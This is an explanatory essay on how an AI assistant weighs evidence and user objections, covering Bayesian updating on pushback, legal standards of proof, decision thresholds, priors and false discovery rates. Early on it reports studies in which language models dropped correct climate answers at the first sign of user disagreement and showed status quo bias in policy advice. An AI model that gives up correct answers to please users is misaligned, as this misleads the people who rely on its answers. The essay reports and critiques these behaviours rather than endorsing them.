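Suppose the assistant has said that a 20 mph limit would probably make the streets safer, and the user disagrees. The assistant's next step should depend on what the user offers.

If the user offers evidence, such as a study from a town where injuries did not fall, the assistant owes a reply. It should check whether the study exists and how good it is, then change its answer or explain why the study does not change it. Assistants are not especially reliable at this. *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a November 2026 report by UNESCO and University College London, found that the strongest systems in one test were right only 71 to 77% of the time about whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim (allAfrica, 2026).

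If the user only writes "I don't think that's right", the assistant has learned a little. Hahn and Oaksford's approach suggests asking how much more likely the user would be to object if the answer were wrong than if it were right. If users object to 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, an objection is four times as likely when the answer is wrong. An assistant that was 95% confident, or 19 to 1, should then drop to 4.75 to 1, or about 83%, which is a good reason to check the answer again. If it was 99.9% confident, the same objection lowers its confidence only to about 99.6%.

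When the user repeats the objection, the assistant learns almost nothing new. People who have objected once tend to object again whether or not they are right, so the second objection has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The assistant can explain its reasons differently in case the first explanation was unclear. After that, the pragma-dialectical exception applies, and the assistant has no duty to defend the same answer again from the same premises.

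A user who says "prove me wrong" is trying to shift the burden of proof to the assistant. If the user claims that the council lowered the limit to collect more fines, the user should support that claim, and van Eemeren and Grootendorst would count the demand as a breach of their rule. But arguing about who owes proof helps no one if the assistant can look up what the council does with the fines. If it finds nothing either way, it can say that it found no support for the claim. How much that counts against the claim depends on where evidence would have appeared if the claim were true. The demand is fair, though, if the user holds the widely accepted view and the assistant has contradicted it.

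In practice, models often give way too easily. For the UNESCO report, researchers challenged correct answers about climate science from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming to be experts, and finally by inventing evidence. Every model changed some of its answers, and about eight in ten of those changes came at the first sign of disagreement, before the researchers had given any reason, according to allAfrica.

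Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, found something different. Cheon asked three small, openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. The user was neutral, worried, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical, while the question stayed the same. Cheon measured how often the 135,000 answers contained phrases that asserted the scientific consensus, hedged, or presented the issue as an open debate.

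None of the models shifted to false balance. On climate change, Llama asserted the consensus almost three times as often to a strong sceptic as to a neutral user (its score rose from 0.066 to 0.185). Qwen's score rose by about half as much, and its tone softened. Mistral's score hardly changed. Worried users had almost no effect on any model, which suggests that Llama and Qwen were responding to the scepticism and not just to a user who seemed to care. A separate judge comparing pairs of Llama's answers rated the answer to the sceptic as more assertive 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

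Cheon doubts that Mistral seems the steadiest of the three models because it resists users' scepticism. It probably barely picked up on the scepticism in the first place. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity correctly determined whether the user was a strong sceptic every time for Llama and Qwen, but only 72% of the time for Mistral. After five rounds of growing scepticism, Mistral became more assertive too.

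As the pressure grew in the longer conversations, Llama corrected myths more firmly but stated established facts less firmly. Cheon tested few questions in this part, so the size of the effect is uncertain. When the user was a sceptic, Llama corrected climate myths more firmly but vaccine myths slightly less firmly.

The two studies disagree partly because they tested different things. Cheon's users voiced their doubts when they asked the question, while the UNESCO researchers waited for a correct answer and then challenged it. Cheon also counted phrases, and the UNESCO researchers looked at whether the answer changed. The three models in Cheon's study are small and date from 2024 or earlier, and larger ones may behave differently.

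Llama's response stayed on the side of the evidence, but it may not be a good one. A sceptical user has asked for reasons, and more forceful wording does not supply any. Counting assertive phrases cannot show whether Llama's explanations also improved.

### Whether chatbots favour existing policies

In *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović (2026) tested whether chatbots follow something like Whately's rule. Status quo bias is the tendency to prefer an option because it is already in place. In one scenario, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advised against the pause. When the pause was already policy and the staffer asked whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

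ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports an experiment on six chatbots. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality, with different user roles and phrasings. They ran each scenario on every chatbot with trade-offs of every size from 1% to 100%, once with the plan as a new initiative and once with the plan already in place. Another AI model sorted the 28,800 answers into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

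On average, the chatbots advised going ahead with a plan about 70% of the time if it already existed, but only about 34% of the time if it was new. The choice of chatbot explained just 6.2% of the variation, so the pattern seems to be widespread. Two newer models from 2026 also showed it.

The researchers also reported an odds ratio of 7.5, which DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, misreads as meaning that the models were "7.5 times more likely" to advise staying the course. The models gave a go-ahead 70% of the time for existing plans and 34% of the time for new ones, and 7.5 times 34% would be an impossible 255%. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The odds of a go-ahead were therefore 70/30, or 2.33, for existing plans and 34/66, or 0.52, for new ones. The ratio of these odds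 is about 4.5.

The most likely reason for the remaining gap between 4.5 and 7.5 is the order of averaging. The 4.5 comes from pooling all the answers and then comparing the two totals. Researchers usually analyse this kind of data with a regression that compares new and existing versions of the same scenario, with the same chatbot and the same size of trade-off. Such a regression tends to give larger odds ratios, though both calculations are correct. Suppose there were only two plans, and the chatbots approved one 57% of the time and the other 11% of the time when they were new. If putting a plan in place multiplies its odds of approval by 7.5, the approval rates rise to 91% and 48%. The averages are then 34% for new plans and just under 70% for existing ones, almost exactly as in the experiment, but the odds ratio between those averages is only about 4.4.

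For most purposes, "about twice as often" is the more useful summary. The researchers' university, the University of Waterloo, uses a similar one in its press release, *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026).

Another explanation for the result is that the chatbots tend to say no. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which language models favoured inaction more than people did, and leaned towards "no" even when a rewording made "yes" the equivalent answer. In the turbine scenario, a chatbot that always says no will reject the pause when it is proposed and refuse to repeal it once it is in place. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask the chatbots whether to keep an existing pause, since a model that favours the status quo should then say yes.

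An earlier experiment suggests that a preference for "no" only partly explains why models favor the status quo. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) adapted a test that William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser had given to people in 1988. AI agents chose among four ways of dividing a safety budget, and the description of the current division varied. All of them showed considerable status quo bias, even though they were picking from a list and could not answer "no". The bias was weaker in GPT-4o.

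People also prefer existing arrangements to proposed ones. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a large representative sample rated a town layout that put walking and cycling ahead of driving. Those who read that the layout was planned rated it lower than those who read that it already existed. This difference in description affected ratings more than whether the person was a cyclist or a regular driver. Models may have learned this preference from human writing, though none of these experiments tested where it comes from.

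Wynes and colleagues found no strong sign of the effect in recipes or advice on home heating. The chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to users whose old car was electric, but the researchers call this result tentative. The suggestion may also be good advice, because such a user probably has a charger at home.

### When it is reasonable to favour the status quo

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce something has to explain why the present amount is about right. If they cannot, there is reason to suspect bias. Suppose turbines pause for 14 nights a year, and an assistant advises against both 10 nights and 20. It might have a good explanation, for example that most of the birds pass within two weeks. But if someone picked 14 because it was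 a round number of weeks, the assistant has no reason to defend it. The test thus removes the advantage that Whately gave to existing arrangements, so their defenders owe reasons too.

Bostrom and Ord, writing about whether to enhance human intelligence, added a second test for people who pass the first. Suppose a chemical in the water will make everyone less intelligent, and a permanent treatment would cancel the effect. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later the chemical disappears, so people will become more intelligent than they were at the start unless someone reverses the treatment. Anyone who would not reverse it cannot object to higher intelligence as such. Wynes and colleagues similarly changed which turbine policy was already in place but kept the trade-off the same.

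A person can pass these tests and still favour the status quo, because change has its own costs. Suppose introducing the pause would cost €100,000 in new software and contracts, and scrapping it later would cost the same. If the pause is worth €60,000 more than the electricity it wastes, an operator without one should not introduce it, and an operator that has one should keep it. The chatbot's two answers about the turbines would both be correct. But if the pause is worth €1 million more than the electricity, both operators should have one. The cost of switching can justify different answers only when it exceeds the difference in value between the options. An assistant that relies on this cost should say so, because the user may know that the software is already installed.

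Risk is another good reason for caution, especially when a change is hard to undo. The worst problems with an existing policy have usually had time to appear, and people may have made plans that depend on it. These reasons are weaker if the town can try a 20 mph limit on a few roads and return to the old limit after a year.

None of this applies to matters of fact. Changing a belief about whether slower traffic is safer disrupts nothing, so an established opinion deserves weight only as far as it reflects good evidence. Wynes suggests in the University of Waterloo release that favouring the status quo might be very good for things like proven medical advice. But such advice deserves trust because it has been proven, and a long-standing treatment that nobody has tested does not deserve the same trust.

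An assistant can also be wrong about what the status quo is. Wynes and colleagues found that chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users who said they were from Norway, where most new cars are electric, than to Canadians. But in both countries, the chatbots recommended electric cars less often than people were already buying them. This may be because models learn from texts that are some years old. Wynes advises users to ask the chatbot to make the case for something new, and *Advising or Convincing?* suggests that current models would do this well. Most users will not think to ask, so an assistant that is about to recommend leaving things as they are should first check whether it would recommend introducing the current arrangement today.

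## Third step: how much proof is enough, and what the law teaches

Once an assistant knows which side owes reasons, it has to decide how strong those reasons must be. Courts have set standards for this. In 1995 a criminal jury acquitted the former American football player O. J. Simpson of two murders, and in 1997 a civil jury held him responsible for the same deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* explains that the verdicts are compatible because a civil jury needs less proof than a criminal one.

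### What the legal standards mean

American courts decide most civil cases, such as a dispute over an unpaid bill, by a "preponderance of the evidence", which means that the claim is more likely true than not. British courts call this standard the "balance of probabilities". More serious civil matters, such as ending a parent's rights over a child, require "clear and convincing evidence". Criminal convictions require proof "beyond a reasonable doubt". Police officers can act on less proof. They need reasonable suspicion to stop and frisk someone, and probable cause to make an arrest.

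Courts express these standards in words, but researchers have asked judges to translate them into percentages. Judicature's *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey of 124 judges, nearly all from state courts. McCauliff had asked federal judges similar questions for *Burdens of Proof* (1982).

| Standard | What it allows | Average in Judicature | Average in McCauliff |
|---|---|---|---|
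| Reasonable suspicion | A brief stop and a search for weapons | 42% | 30% |
| Probable cause | An arrest or a search | 50% | 45% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | A verdict in most civil cases | 54% | 55% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Ending a parent's legal rights | 73% | 75% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | A criminal conviction | 90% | 90% |

Judges' answers varied a lot around these averages. Of the 171 federal judges who gave a percentage for proof beyond a reasonable doubt, 21 chose 100%, a standard no prosecution could meet. In a smaller survey of judges in one New York district, the answers ranged from 76% to 95%.

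Jurors seem to see less difference between the standards. *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (Simon and Mahan, 1971) reports a survey of 69 jurors in Illinois, who on average put reasonable doubt at 7.9 out of 10 and preponderance at 7.3. Judicature also describes an experiment in which mock jurors' verdicts changed when they were told to be 51%, 71% or 91% sure, but not when the legal definitions were reworded. People who write instructions for an assistant might likewise get more consistent results from a number than from a phrase like "strong evidence".

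These surveys have influenced a court case. A robbery victim in Washington, D.C. identified a teenager as one of the robbers and rated her certainty at "seven or eight" on a scale of one to ten. There was no other evidence against him. In 2004 an appeals court overturned the finding of guilt, partly because few of the judges in Simon and Mahan's survey would have considered 80% certainty enough to convict. A dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold".

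An assistant can learn more from the order of the standards than from the exact percentages. As evidence that a man robbed someone grows, it may justify a stop, then an arrest, and finally a conviction. Similarly, a slight hint is enough for an assistant to run a search, but it needs more evidence to mention an allegation and much more to state it as fact.

### Working out a threshold from the cost of mistakes

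Suppose a claim has probability p of being true. If the assistant states it as fact, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p. Call the cost of a false statement F, so the expected cost of stating the claim is (1 − p) × F. If the assistant leaves the claim out, it withholds a truth with probability p. Call the cost of that W, so the expected cost of leaving the claim out is p × W. Stating the claim is better when (1 − p) × F is less than p × W, which rearranges to:

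**p > F / (F + W)**

If stating a falsehood and withholding a truth are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which matches the ordinary civil standard. If stating a falsehood is ten times as bad, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. That is close to the probability judges give for proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and it fits the English jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

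The American law professor John Kaplan applied this reasoning to trials in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968). *Session 13*, MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes on the article, gives an equivalent formula. The formula does not determine how bad each mistake is. According to *n Guilty Men* (Volokh, 1997), the medieval philosopher Maimonides thought it better to acquit a thousand guilty people than to execute one innocent person. That ratio raises the threshold to 0.999.

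Kaplan concluded that the probability of guilt needed to convict should vary with the crime and even with the defendant. Judges do not seem to work this way. Simon and Mahan asked judges how sure they would have to be to convict for each of 14 crimes, including forgery and murder, and their answers varied only slightly from crime to crime. An assistant can make a much wider range of mistakes, so it has more reason to vary its threshold. The harms assigned to mistakes below are only illustrative.

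| What the assistant might write | Cost if false (F) | Cost of withholding it if true (W) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This doctor falsified the trial data" (about a named person) | 50 | 1 | 0.98 |
| "These medicines may be dangerous together, so ask a pharmacist first" | 1 | 20 | 0.05 |
| "Switzerland won the first Eurovision Song Contest" | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A false accusation can end someone's career, while a user can often find a true one elsewhere if the assistant withholds it. Withholding a true accusation does more harm if the user is about to join the doctor's next trial. If W rises to 10, the threshold falls to 50/60, or about 0.83. Even then, telling the user what to check before signing up is better than making the accusation.

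For the medicines, a 5% chance of a dangerous interaction is enough to justify a warning, because a needless warning leads only to an extra phone call, while a missed one could put someone in hospital. As with the ladder, this low threshold applies only to the advice, not to the claim that "these medicines interact". The assistant should still use warnings selectively, because people stop reading them if every answer has one.

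The trivia question shows how much the standard of proof depends on what the user wants. In a pub quiz where a wrong answer scores the same as a blank, F is zero and even a guess with a 20% chance of being right is worth giving. Someone writing a book about Eurovision would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

How much proof is enough depends only on the ratio between the harms of the two possible mistakes. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) criticises the usual defence of the criminal standard, pointing out that high stakes make mistaken acquittals worse too, and that multiplying both harms by the same number doesn't change the standard. An assistant should therefore not require extra proof just because a question is about health. If a user describes the symptoms of a heart attack, holding back is the more dangerous mistake.

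If its probabilities are accurate, an assistant with a threshold of 0.91 should expect at most 9% of what it states as fact to be false. The real share will be lower because many claims are far above the threshold. How often the assistant withholds truths depends on how many true claims fall below 0.91. For the same reason, a court with this threshold will not necessarily acquit ten guilty people for every innocent person it convicts.

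### When people adapt to the standard

Kaplow's main objection is that Kaplan's formula takes behaviour as given, when in fact the standard of proof changes how people behave. A lower standard deters harmful acts because more of the people who commit them expect to lose in court. It also discourages useful acts that a court might mistake for harmful ones. For example, a doctor who fears a mistaken malpractice verdict may turn away high-risk patients. The best standard depends on the size of these two effects, and the probability that a particular defendant is guilty is little help in estimating either.

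A stricter standard of proof can send more innocent people to prison. Suppose police investigate 100 burglaries a year, and 5% of the investigations end with an innocent person in prison. A stricter standard cuts this to 4%, but burglars are now less afraid of conviction, and the number of burglaries investigated rises to 150. The number of innocent people sent to prison each year rises from five to six.

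Not every economic analysis favours abandoning the usual standard. *Preponderance of Evidence* presents a model in which the ordinary civil standard gives people the strongest possible incentive to be careful, even when the two sides have unequal access to evidence. But that result covers only how careful people are, while Kaplow also counts the useful activities they give up.

Kaplow thinks a rule closer to Kaplan's formula is right for decisions about the future, as when a doctor chooses a treatment or a regulator decides whether to approve a drug. Many questions to an assistant are of this kind, such as whether to take an umbrella, where the user does not affect the weather.

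However, people will adapt to an assistant's standard for repeating accusations. If it repeats any accusation that appears on two websites, someone with a grudge can set up two websites. If it requires a court judgment, a company can avoid one by settling every case in private. Whoever sets the standard should therefore consider who could exploit it, as well as how bad each mistake would be.

### When the other side holds the evidence

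Courts sometimes shift a burden to the party that can most easily get the evidence. In *Ybarra v. Spangard*, a California case from 1944, a patient woke up from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. He had been unconscious and could not say who had hurt him, so the court held that the doctors and nurses had to explain what had happened. Similarly, under European Union law, once an employee proves facts that suggest discrimination at work, the employer has to prove that there was none, because the employer usually has the records of pay and promotion.

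One reason for such rules is that an employer can print its pay records in minutes. Another is that silence can itself be evidence. Suppose 90% of fair employers would produce their records when a court asks, but only 30% of unfair ones would. Then an unfair employer is seven times as likely to stay silent as a fair one (70% versus 10%). The rule also gives employers a reason to keep good records.

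An assistant has to be careful with this argument because it cannot order anyone to produce evidence. A company that has published no injury figures may never have been asked for them, and most safe companies may not publish theirs either. Silence is stronger evidence when a regulator or journalist has asked for the figures and the company has refused.

Sometimes the assistant holds the evidence. If it has just edited a user's files and the user thinks one is missing, the assistant may have the only full record of what it did. It should check that record and show the user the relevant part, instead of asking the user to prove that the file existed.

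### Gatecrashers and buses

Many lawyers and philosophers doubt that a high probability is enough for legal proof. In a hypothetical case from 1977 by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, a rodeo has 1,000 spectators but only 499 of them paid. Nobody issued tickets, so there is no way to tell who paid. Each spectator is 50.1% likely to be a gatecrasher, which is above the civil threshold. On probability alone, the organisers could sue all 1,000, win every case, and collect money from 499 people who had already paid.

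In another famous example, a bus runs down Mrs. Brown, who is color-blind and cannot tell which company owned it. The Blue Bus company owns 80% of the buses in town and the Red Bus company owns the rest. If 80% is enough proof, Blue Bus will have to pay for every such accident, including those that Red Bus caused. The example is based on a real case from 1945, which the injured driver lost.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to explain why these verdicts seem wrong. One is that the evidence is incomplete. If Mrs. Brown offers only market shares, the court may wonder why she has not looked for timetables or repair records. But this does not explain the rodeo case, where there is no more evidence to find. Christian Dahlman argues instead that such verdicts do not encourage anyone to obey the law, since a spectator who pays is as likely to lose in court as one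 who climbs the fence.

Others accept verdicts based on statistics alone and argue that our intuitions against them are mistaken. Eyewitnesses are often unreliable, and a court that believes a witness who is right 70% of the time but ignores statistical evidence that is right 80% of the time will make more mistakes than one that relies on the statistics. This is a good argument if accuracy is all that matters, but it is unlikely to satisfy a spectator who paid and was found liable anyway.

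An assistant can face a similar problem. Suppose a survey found that 60% of landlords in a city wrongly keep deposits, and a user asks whether a particular landlord does. The assistant can report the survey, which is useful to someone about to sign a lease, but it should not say that this landlord wrongly keeps deposits, because 60% is below the 0.98 threshold for accusations. That threshold would, however, allow an accusation against any one of 100 prisoners if 99 of them had killed a guard and nobody knew which one took no part. For claims about named people, it therefore seems sensible to also require some evidence about that person in particular, such as a tenant's complaint or a court record.

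Such a rule would be a mistake for most other claims. For example, we don't need evidence about a particular lottery ticket to say that it will almost certainly lose.

### Claims with several parts

Suppose a user asks whether a factory killed the fish in a river. The answer is yes only if the factory dumped solvent in the river and the solvent killed the fish. If each part has a probability of 0.6 and the two are independent, the probability of both is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, so the whole claim is probably false even though each part is more likely true than not.

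Courts usually let a claimant win by proving each part of a claim to the required standard, even though the whole claim may fall short of it. Lawyers call this the conjunction paradox. If courts required a probability of 0.5 for the whole claim, a claimant with two independent parts would have to prove each to about 0.71.

Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, replies that civil courts do not really use a threshold of 0.5. They compare the claimant's story with the defendant's and choose the more probable one. There are four possible stories about the river:

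| Story | Probability |
|---|---|
| The factory dumped solvent, and it killed the fish. | 0.36 |
| The factory dumped solvent, but something else killed the fish. | 0.24 |
| The factory dumped nothing, but solvent from elsewhere killed the fish. | 0.24 |
| The factory dumped nothing, and something other than solvent killed the fish. | 0.16 |

The factory's lawyers have to choose one of the last three stories, and each is less probable than the claimant's, so the claimant wins. Cheng does not let the factory add the three probabilities together, because a trial is meant to arrive at one account of what happened. The philosopher Rafal Urbaniak objects that the factory's real position is that the claimant's story is false, and the probability that it is false is 0.64.

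Cheng's comparison also offers an explanation of the bus case. Cheng assumes that both sides start with even odds, so the court only has to ask how much more probable the evidence is under one story than under the other. Blue Bus would own 80% of the buses whichever company hit Mrs. Brown, so the ratio is about 1 and she has proved nothing. A witness who saw a blue bus would be different, because such testimony is more likely if the bus was blue. (Dahlman disputes the calculation and thinks that the ratio for the market share is well above 1.)

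Cheng acknowledges that starting from even odds can favor the less likely account. Suppose 85% of a city's taxis are green and 15% are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that a blue taxi caused an accident. The testimony is four times as likely if the taxi was blue as if it was green, so the blue company would lose under Cheng's rule. But out of 100 such accidents, the witness would correctly report 12 blue taxis and mistake 17 green ones for blue. The taxi would be blue in only 12 of those 29 cases, or 41%.

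*Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof* (Allen and Stein, 2013) rejects both Cheng's and Kaplow's calculations. It argues that courts should compare how plausible the two sides' stories are without mathematical probability, because this is closer to how people naturally reason.

An assistant should choose between these approaches based on the question. If the user asks what most likely killed the fish, the assistant can compare the explanations and name the factory's solvent as the leading one, while making clear that it is probably not the right one. If the user asks whether the factory killed the fish, 0.36 is far too low for a yes. The assistant should answer the two parts separately, so the user can also see where more evidence would help.

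The same arithmetic applies to long answers. If an answer contains ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. A user who relies on the whole answer therefore needs a higher threshold for each claim than a user who relies on only one.

### Whether an assistant can just report the probability

Scientists have had a similar debate. Rudner held that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. He wrote that we should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

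Richard Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who have to act. Jeffrey pointed out that one hypothesis can matter to many decisions, and a mistake does more harm in some than in others, so no single threshold could suit them all. For example, a 97% chance that a mushroom is edible is enough to label a photograph of it but not to eat it.

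Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 97% has also accepted a hypothesis: that the probability is 97%. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence in something is not the same as accepting a claim about that degree of confidence.

Heather Douglas (2000) made a stronger objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. Scientists have to make many uncertain choices long before they can calculate a probability, and the final probability depends on those choices. Douglas describes how different pathologists looked at the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist classifying a borderline slide risks needless regulation by calling it a tumour, or leaving people exposed by calling it harmless.

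In later work, Douglas argued that scientists' values may help decide how much evidence is enough but must not replace evidence. An assistant should observe the same limit. It can require more proof for an accusation because a false one would do great harm, but that potential harm does not make the accusation less likely to be true.

Jeffrey's approach suits an assistant in one respect, because the assistant often does not know what its users will do with an answer. But users act on its answers, and a probability may not help them if they misunderstand it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%. Judicature describes a study of 556 people in which readers took the phrase to mean 65 to 75%. They understood best when they saw the words and the number together.

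Qualifying a claim also has a drawback, since it makes an answer longer and gives the user more to work out. Suppose a false statement does 10 units of harm, withholding a truth does 1, and a qualified statement such as "this is about 80% likely" always does 0.5. The assistant should then leave the claim out below 50% probability, qualify it between 50% and 95%, and state it as fact only above 95%. Without the option to qualify, the threshold for stating the claim was 91%. If qualifying did only 0.1 units of harm, it would be the best choice from 10% to 99%. Jeffrey in effect treats this harm as zero, which is more reasonable in a scientific paper than in a chat with someone who wants to know whether to see a doctor tonight.

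Stating a probability does much more harm for some claims. "There is a 30% chance that your neighbour is a thief" could ruin a friendship, and it would harm the neighbour even if the number were accurate. Reporting the probability also does not help when the assistant has to act. An assistant that manages someone's email must either delete a suspicious message or keep it. It can ask the user first, but the user will turn the feature off if it asks about every message.

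An assistant can therefore follow Jeffrey for the main claim in an answer, especially when users have different things at stake. It still needs thresholds for everything it states without comment or does on the user's behalf.

### What does not carry over from courts

Courts cannot leave a case undecided, and their verdicts have to last, because people could not plan their lives if courts reopened cases whenever new evidence appeared. An assistant can change its answer when a better study comes out, so it can state some claims on weaker evidence than a court would need. This is less true when the user will act on the answer at once and is unlikely to ask again.

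Courts also keep some relevant evidence from jurors. Kaplan approved of hiding a defendant's criminal record, even though it affects the probability of guilt, because jurors who knew about it might convict an innocent person. An assistant usually has no such reason to ignore evidence. If a user asks whether to lend money to a company that has gone bankrupt twice, the assistant should mention the bankruptcies.

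The even odds in Cheng's account are a way to be fair to two litigants. An assistant can start with very low odds that the earth is flat without treating anyone unfairly. How low the odds should be for less obvious claims is a question about priors.

Criminal courts demand so much proof because the state can lock people up. An assistant that applied their standard to everything would give chemicals and government policies a protection meant for people. Evidence that a solvent is 80% likely to harm workers falls short of proof beyond a reasonable doubt, but the workers would still want to know, and they could protect themselves with gloves and an open window.

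## Fourth step: how doubtful to be at the start

Two people can demand the same standard of proof, read the same study, and still disagree because one of them doubted the claim more to begin with. So an assistant also needs a starting doubt for each claim. Scientists have a convention for this, the null hypothesis, and Bayes' rule shows how much evidence it takes to overcome a given doubt. An assistant has the added difficulty that its starting doubts date from when its training data ends.

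### What a null hypothesis can and cannot show

The statistician Ronald Fisher explained the null hypothesis in *The Design of Experiments* (1935) with the example of a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. He proposed giving her eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and asking her to pick out the four with milk first. The null hypothesis is that she is guessing. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so a guesser has a 1.4% chance of a perfect score. Researchers usually reject the null hypothesis if chance would produce a result at least as good less than 5% of the time. They would therefore reject it after a perfect score, but not after three correct cups, because a guesser does at least that well 24% of the time.

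The 1.4% is the probability of a perfect score if she is guessing. People often confuse it with the probability that she is guessing, which requires a prior to calculate.

The larger a study is, the more its failure to reject the null hypothesis counts as evidence against an effect. Suppose a drug reduces the share of people who catch a cold in winter from 40% to 30%. A trial with 50 people in each group has only about an 18% chance of finding a significant difference, so "no significant effect" is the likely result whether or not the drug works. With 500 people in each group, the chance is about 91%, so a trial that finds no significant effect is good evidence that the drug reduces colds by less than that. An assistant should therefore check the size of a trial that found no effect before concluding that the drug does not work.

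### Why the claimant has to prove an effect

There are far more possible effects than real ones. A laboratory that tests 1,000 useless compounds at the 5% level should expect about 50 of them to look effective. Researchers also choose what to measure and when to stop, and a positive result is better for their careers. Particle physicists look for signals in so many places that they use a much stricter threshold. Chance alone would produce a signal as strong as the one they announced for the Higgs boson in 2012 about once in 3.5 million tries.

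Strict limits also cause researchers to miss real effects. *Redefine Statistical Significance* (Benjamin et al., 2018) proposed lowering the usual limit for new discoveries from 5% to 0.5%. A study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect under the old limit would have only a 50% chance under the new one, unless the researchers recruited about 70% more people.

People can die when a discovery is missed. *Cumulative Meta-Analysis of Therapeutic Trials for Myocardial Infarction* (Lau et al., 1992) combined 33 trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, in heart attack patients. Most of the trials were too small to find a significant benefit on their own. But by 1973 the first eight trials, with 2,432 patients in total, had together shown that the drug saved lives. Researchers then ran 25 more trials with 34,542 patients, and most doctors did not adopt such drugs until the late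 1980s.

### From Hume to Sagan

David Hume argued in "Of Miracles" (1748) that anyone who hears of a miracle should believe the witness only if it would be a greater miracle for the witness to be lying or mistaken. He thought no report of a religious miracle had ever passed this test, but that testimony could in principle be strong enough. For example, he would have believed that the whole earth went dark for eight days in January 1600 if writers in every language agreed that it had.

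Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a numerical example of the idea in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). Someone draws a ball from an urn that holds 999 black balls and one white one, and a witness who is right nine times out of ten reports that it was white. In 10,000 draws, the witness would correctly report 9 white balls and mistake 999 black ones for white, so the report has less than a 1% chance of being true.

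Now suppose the balls are numbered 1 to 1,000 and the witness reports number 79. That draw was just as improbable, but the report is 90% likely to be true, because a mistaken witness had 999 wrong numbers to choose from and would rarely have picked 79. So a low prior is not always a reason for doubt, because it also matters how often errors and lies produce that particular report. Few people doubt the winning lottery numbers in a newspaper, but many would doubt a stranger who claimed to have won.

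The sociologist Marcello Truzzi wrote in 1978 that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary proof. The astronomer Carl Sagan made a similar version famous in the television series *Cosmos* in 1980: "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". (The English clergyman Benjamin Bayly had published much the same thought in the early 1700s.)

### Working it out with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule makes the slogan precise. In its simplest form, it uses odds:

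**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 pills sold to prevent colds really works, so the odds for a new pill are 1 to 999. A trial then finds an effect, a result that is 20 times as probable if the pill works as if it does not. The odds are now 20 to 999, a probability of 20/1,019, or about 2%. The claim is almost 20 times as probable as before, but it is still almost certainly false. If the starting probability had been 50%, the same result would have raised it to about 95%.

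"Extraordinary evidence" then means evidence with a likelihood ratio large enough to outweigh the prior. The claim about the pill needs a ratio of 999 to reach 50%, and 9,990 to reach a threshold of 10/11. No single piece of evidence has to be remarkable. Three independent trials with a ratio of 20 each have a combined ratio of 8,000, which raises the claim's probability to 89%. Three trials with the same flaw provide much weaker evidence, because one mistake could explain all three results.

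An assistant should not assign a prior of exactly zero to any claim that could conceivably be true, because no evidence could raise it.

### How often positive findings are true

If all you know about a study is that its result was significant at the 5% level, its likelihood ratio is at most 20. The ratio reaches 20 only if the study detects every real effect, and most studies miss some. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, John Ioannidis (2005) used this reasoning to show that the share of positive findings that are true depends on the prior odds, the study's power (its chance of detecting a real effect), and bias.

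Suppose researchers test 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Chance alone makes 50 of the 1,000 false ones look true.

| Kind of study | True hypotheses with a positive result | False hypotheses with a positive result | Share of positive findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% power, no bias | 80 | 50 | 62% |
| 20% power, no bias | 20 | 50 | 29% |
| 80% power, with bias | 86 | 335 | 20% |

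In the last row, 30% of the results that should have been negative come out positive, for example because the researchers tried several analyses and published the best one. Ioannidis estimated that 85% of positive findings are true in large, careful trials of treatments with an even chance of working, but only about 0.1% are true in searches through huge numbers of unlikely candidates.

Ioannidis assumed these priors and amounts of bias rather than measuring them. In *An estimate of the science-wise false discovery rate* (2014), Leah Jager and Jeffrey Leek tried to estimate the error rate from published results, and concluded that about 14% of positive findings in five leading medical journals were false. Ioannidis rejected their method.

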